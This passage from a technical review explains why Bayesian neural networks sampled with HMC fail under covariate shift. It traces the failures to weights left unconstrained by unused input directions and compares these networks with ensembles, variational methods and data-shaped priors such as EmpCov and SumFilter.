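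The difference is also visible in the raw weights. The weights into one MAP-trained unit, arranged as a 28-by-28 picture, form a clear structure that fades to zero near the border. The same picture for an HMC sample looks like random noise.

For components with exactly zero variance, the proof guarantees this agreement because the posterior equals the prior there. A mismatch would only have meant that the sampler was faulty. The result is more informative for components with a little variance, which the proof does not cover. The weights stayed close to the prior there too, so the problem is not limited to perfect linear dependences.

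### Noise in chosen directions

Free weights do no harm unless a test image activates them. To test this step, Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test digits along only 50 components at a time, either the 50 with the lowest variance or the 50 with the highest. For a set $K$ of components and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrupted image is

$$x' = x + \sum_{k \in K} \varepsilon_k\, p_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

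The input to a first-layer unit then changes by $\sum_k \varepsilon_k\, p_k^\top w$. Along the 50 lowest components, each projection $p_k^\top w$ in an HMC sample has a typical size of $\alpha$, so the change has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{50}$, or $0.71\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. For the MAP network, the standard deviation is close to zero. Along the 50 highest components, the data determine the weights well, so both methods should respond similarly to the noise.

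The results matched these predictions. Noise along the lowest components lowered the BNN's accuracy but hardly affected the MAP network, and the two were similarly robust to noise along the highest components.

This is the best evidence for the explanation because it also counts against a rival one. In the original HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues had suggested that individual HMC samples are worse than conventionally trained networks because they fit the training data less closely, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST digits with noise of standard deviation 3, a single HMC sample did classify only about 20% correctly, compared with nearly 60% for a conventionally trained network. But if a poorer fit were the whole cause, noise along the highest components should also have hurt the BNN more, and it did not. Free weights have no effect on the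 training loss, so even a sample that fit the training data perfectly would be vulnerable to noise in the unused directions.

However, the 50 lowest components in the noise experiment have no variance, because more than 60 of MNIST's 784 pixels are black in every training image. The experiment confirms that these always-black pixels cause damage, but it does not show how much damage comes from components with a little variance. Adding noise to components in the middle of the variance ranking would have tested that.

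### Which corruptions break the dependences

Ordinary corruptions align less closely with the principal components, so Izmailov and colleagues projected corrupted MNIST digits onto the components of the clean training set and compared the spread of the projections. They used whole images for the fully connected network and 5-by-5 patches for the convolutional one.

Independent Gaussian noise raises the variance along every component from $v_k$ to $v_k + \sigma^2$. This is a small change for a component that already varies a lot, but a very large one for a component that was constant in training. The measurements showed this effect in both whole images and patches. Translation left the distribution of patches unchanged, as the patch version of the proof suggests.

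The benchmark accuracies are broadly consistent with the explanation, since both BNNs handled Gaussian noise far worse than moved or enlarged digits. The fully connected BNN is less protected against moved or enlarged digits than the convolutional one, because these digits can cover pixels that were always black in training.

Stripes fit the explanation less well. They also turn dark pixels bright, yet HMC did about as well on them as the MAP network. The stripes may alter the informative pixels so badly that random border weights make little further difference, but nobody has tested this. The team also compared the corruptions using only plots. A stronger test would calculate how much variance each corruption adds in the unused directions and check whether this predicts the BNN's deficit across all 15 corruptions.

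### Brightness, fog and the sum of a filter's weights

The convolutional BNN did worst on brightness and fog, which differ from noise in an important way. Noise leaves the average pixel value roughly unchanged, whereas brightness raises it by 1.44 standard deviations and fog by 0.89. Izmailov and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which every pixel increases by the same amount $c$. At any position away from the image border, a filter with weights $w_{ab}$ then outputs

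$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,(x_{ab} + c) \;=\; \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,x_{ab} \;+\; c\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}$$

where $x_{ab}$ are the pixels under the filter. The first term is the output on the clean image. The second is the same at every position, so the corruption moves the whole output map up or down by $c$ times the sum of the weights. A filter whose weights sum to zero is unaffected.

A large shift can make a filter useless after the ReLU. Suppose a filter's outputs on a clean digit range from −0.5 to 0.5 and its weights sum to −0.5. A sum of this size is typical under the prior, since the sum of 25 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a standard deviation of 0.5.

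| Image | Shift in the output | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Fog, c = 0.89 | −0.45 | −0.95 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, c = 1.44 | −0.72 | −1.22 to −0.22 | 0 everywhere |

The brightened digit does not appear in this filter's output. The convolutional network's first layer has only six filters, so losing two or three would remove much of the information that the later layers depend on.

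This derivation explains why a change in brightness is harmful, but not why it harms BNNs more than MAP networks, because the formula is the same for both. The free-weight argument does not explain the difference either. The sum of a filter's weights determines its response to the average brightness of a patch, and MNIST patches range in brightness from empty background to the inside of a stroke, so the training data should constrain the sum fairly well. The team treats this as a separate problem specific to this setting. A prior that keeps the sums small did improve accuracy on both corruptions, so the sums probably do matter, but brightness and fog are poor evidence for the theory of unused directions.

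### Tiny training sets

With a tiny training set, even clean test digits can activate free weights. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues with the fully connected network, HMC's deficit on clean digits disappeared as the training set grew:

| Training digits | MAP | HMC | HMC's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% | 13.0 points |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% | none |

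They suggest that the deficit disappears because the low-variance directions are much the same throughout MNIST. A sample of 1,000 digits is enough to identify them, and test digits also vary little along them.

By the linear-regression formula for the posterior variance, a posterior trained on 50 digits is wide almost everywhere, including in directions that the training digits use. This weakens the evidence, because uncertainty about these directions, rather than test digits activating unused ones, might explain why the BNN does badly. Deleting from each test digit everything outside the space spanned by the 50 training digits could separate the two explanations. If unused directions are the cause, HMC should then catch up with MAP. The team did not report such a test, and it gave one accuracy per setting without error bars, so the result may partly depend on which 50 digits were in the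 sample.

### Blur and pixelation

The results for the large ResNet-20 are harder to explain, because its BNN did badly on blurred and pixelated images, and blur removes fine detail instead of adding anything new.

Wang and Aitchison provide the mathematics for checking whether blur activates unused input directions. The statistics of natural images are roughly the same at every position, so their principal components are approximately waves of different frequencies. Blurring multiplies each wave by a constant. When the blur is an average over nearby pixels, this constant $b_k$ has a magnitude of at most 1, so the variance along a component changes from $v_k$ to

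$$b_k^2\, v_k \le v_k$$

If clean images have only a small component along a direction, blurring makes that component even smaller. The free weights in the first layer therefore receive no extra input, so they can't be the reason a BNN loses more accuracy than a MAP network on blurred images.

The small gap under motion blur on MNIST fits this analysis reasonably well. The gap need not be zero, because MNIST digits always sit in the middle of the image and blurring can spread ink into the black border. On CIFAR-10, some caution is necessary because Sharma and colleagues found that the HMC samples do not represent the posterior faithfully. A small deficit on one type of blur may be due to the particular chains, but the 25-point deficit on pixelation is probably too large for that.

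Pixelation adds sharp edges to an image where blocks meet. Suppose the brightness of a row of pixels rises steadily and continues the same way beyond both ends. A filter with weights (1, −2, 1) responds only to changes in slope.

| Version | Pixel values | Filter outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blurred, average of three neighbours | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
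| Pixelated, blocks of two | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |

If most training patches were smooth like this row, they would barely constrain how strongly a filter responds to the (1, −2, 1) pattern, and pixelation would then activate the undetermined weights. The input-layer explanation could therefore cover pixelation but not blur. However, real photographs contain many sharp edges, so their patches may constrain these weights well. Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect of corruptions on principal components only for MNIST, so the question remains open for CIFAR-10.

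### Evidence from deeper layers

Blur might still activate free weights further inside the network. Suppose one hidden unit detects the outline of an animal and another detects its fur, and in every training image both output 1 or both output 0. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that connect them to a unit in the next layer. Blur removes the fur but leaves the outline, so the next unit receives only

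$$w_a = \frac{w_a + w_b}{2} + \frac{w_a - w_b}{2}$$

MAP training sets the second term to zero. In a BNN, the term is a random draw with a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.32 for the ResNet's prior variance of 1/5. So removing a feature can break a dependence between hidden units, just as adding noise can between pixels. This extends the argument about dead neurons to active units that always occur together.

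How far such a disturbance spreads depends on the later layers. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, approximate the change that a corruption causes in the output of layer $\ell$ as

$$g^{\ell} \approx J^{\ell}\, W^{\ell} g^{\ell-1}$$

where $g^{\ell-1}$ is the change in the previous layer, $W^{\ell}$ contains the weights, and $J^{\ell}$ contains the slopes of the activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if a unit is active and 0 if it is not, so inactive units block the change. Trinh and colleagues note that later layers can weaken a shift for this reason. But their formula is only accurate for small changes and misses the case in which a corruption switches on an inactive unit, which is exactly what makes dead neurons dangerous. They also studied a different kind of BNN, with random variables attached to the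 units and a single value for each weight, so they did not test the HMC explanation.

Wang and Aitchison ran the closest test, using the public HMC samples of the ResNet-20. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and transforms the features at every layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those of the training images. At the highest corruption intensity, this raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points, compared with 12.4 for the deep ensemble and 13.1 for a single network. Correcting only the input images also improved on plain HMC, but by much less than correcting every layer.

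HMC's larger gain from ShiftMatch is expected if the deeper weights of its samples respond to combinations of features that never occurred in training. But ShiftMatch also partly removes the corruption itself, and in theory can undo a simple blur completely, so it would help even if HMC networks were sensitive to shifted features for some other reason. The experiment shows that much of the damage can be corrected inside the network, but does not establish that free weights cause it.

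In the original study, Izmailov and colleagues found from their HMC samples that most individual weights in the ResNet-20 have a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior. This is compatible with many free directions throughout the network, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Even if the data fixed the sum of 100 weights exactly, each weight would keep 99.5% of its prior standard deviation, so a test has to examine combinations of weights, as in the MNIST experiment.

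No published study appears to have projected the weights of an HMC network's deeper layers onto the principal components of those layers' inputs. This would require recording each layer's inputs on the training images and computing the components separately for every HMC sample, because each sample has its own hidden features. It would still take far less computation than the original sampling.

Izmailov and colleagues also propose a cause that does not depend on any particular layer. They plotted the loss of a conventionally trained 56-layer ResNet on a plane through its weight space, with and without Gaussian noise on the images. The noise increased the loss less at the trained solution than at randomly chosen points in the same region. They argue that posterior samples with low density lie in sharper parts of the loss surface, which makes them more vulnerable to noise. But the random points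 were not posterior samples, so this is weak evidence about BNNs.

### ReLU, augmentation and scale

The small networks differ from the ResNet-20 in ways that could change the size of the effect. They use ReLU, while the ResNet uses Swish, a smooth function that also maps large negative inputs to nearly zero. The result that free weights keep their prior distribution does not depend on the activation function, and Swish should make large disturbances asymmetric much as ReLU does. The ResNet's normalisation layers are a bigger difference. They rescale the features of each image, which limits the size of a disturbance but can also shrink the useful signal. The experiments on small networks cannot show which effect is stronger.

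None of the networks were trained with data augmentation, although most practical image classifiers are. Randomly shifting the training digits by a few pixels would give nonzero values to pixels that are otherwise always black, so the data would begin to constrain the weights attached to those pixels. Random changes in brightness would similarly begin to constrain the sums of filter weights. The usual flips and crops would provide much less information about independent pixel noise. The MNIST results therefore probably overstate the number of free directions in a network trained with augmentation, by an unknown amount that depends on the type of augmentation.

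Longer HMC runs are unlikely to provide a direct test at larger scale. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still describes the ResNet-20 experiment as the largest use of HMC on a BNN, and that network is small by current standards. Larger networks have more surplus weights, which could leave more directions in weight space unconstrained by the data, but they usually also train on more varied images, which would constrain more directions.

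## Why ensembles and cruder approximations are less affected

The deep ensembles in these experiments use the same architecture and training data as the BNNs, but each member is an approximate MAP solution. Weight decay has pushed each member's weights towards zero where the data don't constrain them. When noise brightens the black corners of a digit image, no member's output changes much, so their average doesn't either. Izmailov and colleagues give this as the reason ensembles avoid the problem.

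The free weights in a BNN sample can take any value the prior allows, and all of these values give exactly the same predictions on the training data. The ensemble keeps only the functions with free weights near zero and leaves out others that fit the data equally well. This omission is an error in approximating the posterior, but it protects the ensemble under covariate shift.

A single MAP network has the same protection, so this cannot be why ensembles beat single networks on corrupted images. That advantage comes from disagreement between the members. McAfee and Barnes use an exact identity for the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities summed over the classes (lower is better). If member $i$ gives class $k$ probability $p_i(k)$ and the average over $M$ members is $\bar p(k)$, then

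$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\text{Brier}(p_i) - \text{Brier}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\big(p_i(k)-\bar p(k)\big)^2$$

Suppose an image shows a cat, and two ensemble members assign "cat" probabilities of 90% and 50%, with the rest on "dog". Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble assigns "cat" 70% and scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the disagreement term on the right-hand side. If moving an image along some direction changes none of the members' predictions, it creates no new disagreement, so averaging brings no further improvement.

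Ensemble members trained with weight decay can still disagree. McAfee and Barnes trained their climate networks with it, and the networks disagreed more as the climate shifted. Members can use the informative inputs in different ways, which can make their predictions differ more on unfamiliar data.

### Weight decay and small initial weights

Free weights can end up small because weight decay shrinks them or because they started small. Along a free direction $\tilde c$ in the first layer, the training loss has no gradient, so only weight decay changes $\tilde c^\top w$. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the value after $T$ steps is

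$$\tilde c^\top w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\tilde c^\top w_0$$

Izmailov and colleagues used a weight decay of 100, which matches the prior variance of 1/100 and comes to about 0.0017 per example over 60,000 digits. For example, 100 passes through MNIST in batches of 128 take about 46,900 steps. Over that many steps, a constant learning rate of 0.05 would shrink the free weights to 2% of their initial size. At 0.005, they would keep 68%, so the network would depend mostly on those weights being small at initialization.

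Izmailov and colleagues varied the two causes separately. They first trained both MNIST networks with weight decay strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Weight decay helped on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise, but networks trained without it were still competitive. The team attributes this to small initial weights.

They then turned off weight decay and drew the fully connected network's initial weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$. Smaller values of $b$ gave better accuracy on most corruptions. The table shows how much noise with standard deviation 3 on 100 black pixels would disturb a first-layer unit, assuming the weights on those pixels keep their initial values.

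| Source of the free weights | Standard deviation of each weight | Disturbance to a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, b = 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Initial weights, b = 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| Initial weights, b = 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| Posterior, α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Initial weights, b = 1 | 0.58 | 17 |

The experiment supports the explanation but does not test it in isolation, because changing $b$ also changes the initial values of the weights that the data determine. Changing only the initial weights on always-black pixels would be a cleaner test.

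A comparison of optimisers is harder to interpret. Adam and Adadelta, two common alternatives to SGD, were about as robust as SGD in the convolutional network and somewhat less robust in the fully connected one. L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss, did comparatively poorly. Izmailov and colleagues suspect this was due to a lack of regularisation. However, SGD did well without weight decay, and adding a penalty to L-BFGS did not help.

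### When an ensemble would fail like the posterior

For a linear model, the effect of the initial weights has an exact formula. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers noiseless data with more weights than observations and training without weight decay. Let $x_\perp$ be the part of a test input at right angles to all the training inputs. If the initial weights have variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the prior has variance $\alpha^2$, then

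$$\text{ensemble variance} = \sigma_0^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \alpha^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$$

The two are equal only if $\sigma_0 = \alpha$. Young checked the ensemble formula with 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training points, over a wide range of initial scales. The median error was 1.9%.

Part of this carries over to neural networks. Free first-layer weights do not affect training, so without weight decay they keep their initial distribution and stay independent of what the network learns. If that distribution is the prior, an ensemble's free weights have the same distribution as the BNN's, and the ensemble should suffer the same disturbance. Its other weights would still differ from posterior samples, so its accuracy need not match the BNN's exactly.

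Standard initial weights are usually smaller than weights drawn from the priors in the HMC studies. A common rule for ReLU networks sets the variance of the initial weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs to a unit. For MNIST's 784 pixels, this gives a standard deviation of 0.05, half that of the prior. For a layer with 3-by-3 filters over 64 channels, it gives 0.06, while the prior for the ResNet-20 had a standard deviation of 0.45. Even without weight decay, an ensemble would therefore have much smaller free weights than the BNN.

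He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reach a related result for whole networks. They study extremely wide networks trained on squared error without weight decay. If $f_0$ is the random function that a network computes before training, and $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, the trained network computes

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

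The kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. When $\Theta(x,X)$ is small, training on the inputs $X$ barely changes the output at $x$, so the network stays close to its random initial output there. He et al. prove that an ensemble of such networks varies less than the matching Bayesian posterior, because the initial function lacks some of the randomness that the posterior includes. They add a fixed random function to each member to supply the missing randomness.

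With ten networks, this modification raised the error on MNIST by about 0.2 percentage points but made the ensemble much less confident on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. On a data set of flight delays, the modified ensemble scored slightly worse on flights close in time to the training data and better on most later ones. This is consistent with the HMC results because in these very wide networks the added randomness changes only the spread of the predictions, not their mean. The best guess therefore stays the same, as in linear regression. In the HMC experiments, the free weights also changed the predicted labels.

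An ensemble and the posterior can also agree when neither fails. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose inputs vary in every direction. If the network has exactly as many neurons as it needs and the data are unlimited, the posterior settles on the true function, and its samples differ only in the order of their neurons. Rügamer notes that an ensemble has the same limiting distribution. Because the inputs vary in every direction, no test image can activate a weight that the data leave undetermined.

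### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple distribution $q(w)$, usually a Gaussian, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. The first term is constant along a free direction, so the best choice there is to match the prior. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can do this in any direction, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that it has the same weakness as the exact posterior.

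The mean-field approximation treats all the weights as independent, which usually prevents it from matching the prior along a free direction. If two pixels with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ always have equal values, the data determine $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$. In the exact posterior, a large $w_1$ goes with a small $w_2$. Independent weights cannot compensate for each other, so each must stay close to its mean to keep the sum accurate.

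For linear regression, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the posterior is a Gaussian whose inverse covariance matrix is $A$, the best mean-field variance for weight $i$ is $1/A_{ii}$. With $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and pixels with an average square of $v$, this gives

$$\text{mean-field variance} = \frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + nv/\sigma^2}$$

The table uses $n = 60{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. For the matching pixels, $v = 1$.

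| Free combination | Standard deviation, exact posterior or full covariance | Standard deviation, mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two matching pixels' weights | 0.100 | 0.004 |
| Weight of a pixel that is always 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Weight and bias combination for a pixel that is always −0.4 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Izmailov and colleagues point out the exception of an always-zero pixel. Its free direction involves only one weight, so mean-field inference can match the prior and is just as vulnerable as the posterior. The last row suggests that this exception may matter little in practice. If preprocessing turns black into a negative constant, the free direction also involves the bias, and mean-field inference again makes its variance much too small.

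The fully connected network's MNIST accuracies largely fit this analysis. The table gives mean-field inference's lead in percentage points, with negative values where it was behind.

| Test images | Mean-field's lead over HMC | Mean-field's lead over MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.3 | −8.1 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 | −4.5 |
| Scale | 1.0 | −7.1 |
| Brightness | 46.6 | 18.3 |
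| Stripe | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Canny edges | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Under Gaussian noise, mean-field inference recovers about 70% of HMC's deficit. It has almost no advantage under motion blur, which adds little in the unused directions. Mean-field inference also beats the MAP network by 18 points on brightness and 14 on stripes. Smaller free weights cannot explain this, because MAP training already sets them to about zero. One possible reason, which Izmailov and colleagues did not test, is that mean-field training evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights and so favours solutions that tolerate disturbances.

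### SWAG, dropout and Langevin dynamics

MultiSWAG applies SWAG to several networks. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training. Along a free direction, the data gradient is zero on every minibatch, so only weight decay changes the weights. By late training, their components along that direction are small and hardly vary, so the fitted Gaussian is very narrow there. MultiSWAG's extra samples therefore vary mainly along directions that the data constrain, which may explain why it became more robust as it apparently moved closer to the posterior.

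Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during both training and testing, and treats each prediction as a sample. Izmailov and colleagues argue that the weights are still close to a MAP solution. A zero weight on a black pixel stays harmless whichever other units are off. Dropout on the inputs may also help during training, because switching off one of two matching pixels makes them differ, which lets the data begin to determine both weights. The team did not test SWAG or dropout on corrupted images, so their explanation for these two methods rests on argument alone.

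This reasoning does not extend to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), although SGLD was also more accurate than HMC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With step size $\epsilon$ and fresh standard Gaussian noise $z$, SGLD changes a free weight $u$ by

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha^2}\,u + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,z$$

For small steps, the variance of $u$ approaches $\alpha^2$, the same as in the prior. A long enough SGLD run should therefore be as vulnerable as HMC. Either SGLD had not run long enough for the free weights to spread out, or something else caused much of HMC's deficit on CIFAR-10. Projecting SGLD's weights onto the low-variance components would help decide between these explanations, but Izmailov and colleagues do not report this measurement.

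### When ignoring a direction is a mistake

Ignoring an input that never varied in training is right only if that input has no effect on the label. Suppose a factory predicts whether metal parts will pass a stress test, and its training data include only unpainted parts tested at 20 °C. For one design, the data support log-odds of 2 in favour of passing, a probability of 88%.

The factory now tests a painted part, 3 units from the training data in paint, and a hot part, 3 units away in heat. Paint has no effect, but each unit of heat lowers the log-odds by 1. The ensemble gives both inputs a weight of zero, while the BMA gives each a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

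| Part | True chance of passing | Ensemble | BMA | Expected log-likelihood, ensemble | Expected log-likelihood, BMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted | 88% | 88% | 72% | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Hot | 27% | 88% | 72% | −1.59 | −1.01 |

The ensemble's prediction is exactly right for the painted part but badly overconfident for the hot one. The BMA's most likely outcome for the hot part is also wrong, but the BMA gives it a lower probability. If heat strengthened the parts instead, the ensemble would score better than the BMA (−0.14 against −0.34). Averaged over the two possible effects of heat, the BMA scores better, at −0.68 against the ensemble's −0.86.

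Benchmarks such as MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C contain only corruptions, which by definition leave the label unchanged. They therefore favour methods that ignore unused directions, and they cannot measure how much this harms predictions when an unused direction affects the label.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied such a case with coloured MNIST digits. Colour and shape both identified the digit perfectly in the training images, but colour was random in the test images. Ordinary networks relied on colour, which is easier to learn, and their test accuracy was 12.3%, close to guessing. The team then trained pairs of networks to fit the training data but disagree on unlabelled test images. The better network of each pair reached 90.2% on average. So a function that used shape could fit the training data, but ordinary training did not find it.

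Pagliardini and colleagues expected every member of an ordinary ensemble to fail here, so they did not test one. They did test ordinary ensembles on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue images from different hospitals. Averaging two ordinary networks scored 80.9%, hardly better than the 80.3% for one alone, while a pair trained to disagree reached 91.9%.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows when ordinary ensembles can help. On synthetic data with one simple but noisy feature and several complex but more reliable ones, every network used the simple feature and misclassified the same examples, so the ensemble was no better than its members. When several features were equally simple, different networks learned different ones, and averaging improved accuracy.

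Agreement between ensemble members is weak evidence that they are right. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks used in place of engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

A posterior that keeps the alternative functions might do better in such cases, but the evidence is limited. The closest test is Shift-MNIST, which has ten misleading pixels. BNNs with a Gaussian prior beat the single network on this test with both architectures, perhaps because some posterior samples rely less on those pixels. With the convolutional network, however, the ensemble did even better, so its members must have differed in how much they relied on those pixels.

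## Experiments that change the prior, the temperature or the test inputs

If free weights cause the failures on shifted images, shrinking those weights should prevent the failures. A prior that is narrow along the unused directions would shrink them, and so would a cold posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. Correcting the test images so they no longer activate the free weights should also work, even if the weights stay large. Researchers tried all three as repairs, and the results are also evidence about the cause.

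### A prior shaped by the training images

Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the weights $w$ into each first-layer unit the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Here $\alpha$ is just a scale factor, not a standard deviation as in the usual prior. In a convolutional network, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The later layers keep the usual Gaussian prior.

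Suppose every training input has the same value $c$ along some direction $p$ of length 1, so that $x_i^\top p = c$ for all $i$. If preprocessing has given the inputs a mean of zero, then

$$\Sigma p = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(x_i^\top p) = \frac{c}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = 0$$

and the prior variance along $p$ is $p^\top(\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)\,p = \epsilon$. The data still leave this direction free, so the posterior along it still equals the prior, but the prior is now very narrow. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, noise of standard deviation 3 on 100 black pixels disturbs a first-layer unit by about 0.03. Under the usual prior with variance 1/100, the disturbance is 3.

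The prior variance along a principal component with variance $v_k$ is $\alpha v_k + \epsilon$. Wang and Aitchison show that, apart from the small $\epsilon$, this is equivalent to keeping the usual prior and multiplying each component of the image by its standard deviation before the image enters the network. This scaling removes components that did not vary in the training data and shrinks low-variance components relative to the others.

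This protection has a drawback, because a direction that varies little can still be informative. The linear-regression formula for the posterior variance gives a rough idea of how large the drawback is. The table compares the usual prior (variance 1/100) with an EmpCov prior that has $\alpha = 1/100$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, assuming 60,000 observations with noise variance 1.

| Input variance v | Posterior standard deviation, usual prior | Posterior standard deviation, EmpCov | Mean weight as a share of the least-squares estimate, usual prior | Same share, EmpCov |
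|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.003 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 86% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 98% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At an input variance of 0.01, EmpCov reduces the random part of the weight by three quarters but also removes most of the information the data provide about it. This is worthwhile if low-variance input directions contain mostly noise, as they probably do in photographs.

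Izmailov and colleagues tested the EmpCov prior with HMC on the fully connected MNIST network and the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The prior improved accuracy under every shift tested, most of all under noise and the domain shifts to SVHN and STL-10, and made the BNNs competitive with deep ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the BNN with EmpCov was the only version that consistently matched the ensembles on log-likelihood and calibration error.

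The exception was CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, on which the BNN still did worse than a single network. Reducing contrast shrinks the differences between pixels and adds almost nothing in unused directions. Free first-layer weights therefore cannot explain much of this failure, and a prior that shrinks them is unlikely to fix it.

### Noise and brightness need different repairs

EmpCov was less successful with the convolutional MNIST network. It raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. But it made little difference on brightness and fog, and slightly lowered accuracy on stripes.

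Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. EmpCov does not keep this sum small, and probably gives it a wider prior than any other combination of the filter's weights, because image patches usually vary most in average brightness.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a second prior, SumFilter, which multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace distribution on the sum of each first-layer filter's weights:

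$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I)\times \text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{a,b} w_{ab} \,\Big|\, 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

A small $\gamma$ keeps the sum close to zero while leaving the individual weights free to vary. SumFilter greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog. With it, the convolutional BNN performed about as well as the single network or better on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and Canny edges. SumFilter did not help with the added Gaussian noise, and in the fully connected network it improved accuracy only on brightness and fog.

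EmpCov fixes the convolutional BNN's failures on noise but not on brightness, while SumFilter fixes those on brightness but not on Gaussian noise. This is good evidence that the BNN had two separate faults. It also limits what the theory of unused directions can explain, since the worst failures on MNIST, where accuracy fell to about 10%, were on brightness and fog.

Tests with a wider family of priors show how much accuracy depends on the treatment of low-variance directions. These PCA priors (named after principal component analysis) replace the variance $v_k$ in EmpCov with any function of the component's rank $k$. Izmailov and colleagues tried $\lambda^k$ with several values of $\lambda$ below 1. Smaller values, which shrink the low-ranked components faster, improved accuracy under Gaussian noise and zigzags but reduced it on fog and moved digits. Izmailov and colleagues also describe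 how EmpCov itself could do harm. If people wrote digits on patterned wallpaper, the pattern might vary far more than the digits, and EmpCov would favour weights that respond to the wallpaper.

### Priors that ignore the training images

A sceptic might suspect that EmpCov works simply because it makes the first-layer weights smaller overall. The searches over ordinary priors count against this. Narrowing the Gaussian prior makes every weight smaller, yet on MNIST no width brought the BNN up to the level of the single network. Changing the shape of the distribution did not solve the problem either:

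- The Student-t prior has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it allows a few large weights among many small ones. In the fully connected network it matched or beat the single network on moved, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, but it did much worse under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.
- The exp-norm prior has a density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^p/2\alpha^2)$, which is Gaussian for $p = 2$ and has heavier tails for smaller $p$. It matched the single network on shot noise and beat it on stripes, but it lost on the other corruptions and was less accurate on clean digits than the other priors.

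The theory predicts this for priors that treat the weights as independent, such as the Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t. A weight on a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its prior distribution, so heavier tails only change how the random weights that noise activates are distributed.

The prior's width may still explain why the Laplace version failed so badly on brightness and fog. For MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues list a Laplace scale of $\sqrt{1/6}$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58, nearly six times that of the Gaussian prior. Under the Laplace prior, the sum of a filter's 25 weights has a standard deviation of 2.9 instead of 0.5. The data constrain this sum, so the difference should be smaller under the posterior. Even so, the MNIST comparison between Laplace and Gaussian priors partly reflects their different widths. On CIFAR-10, the two priors had the same standard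 deviation.

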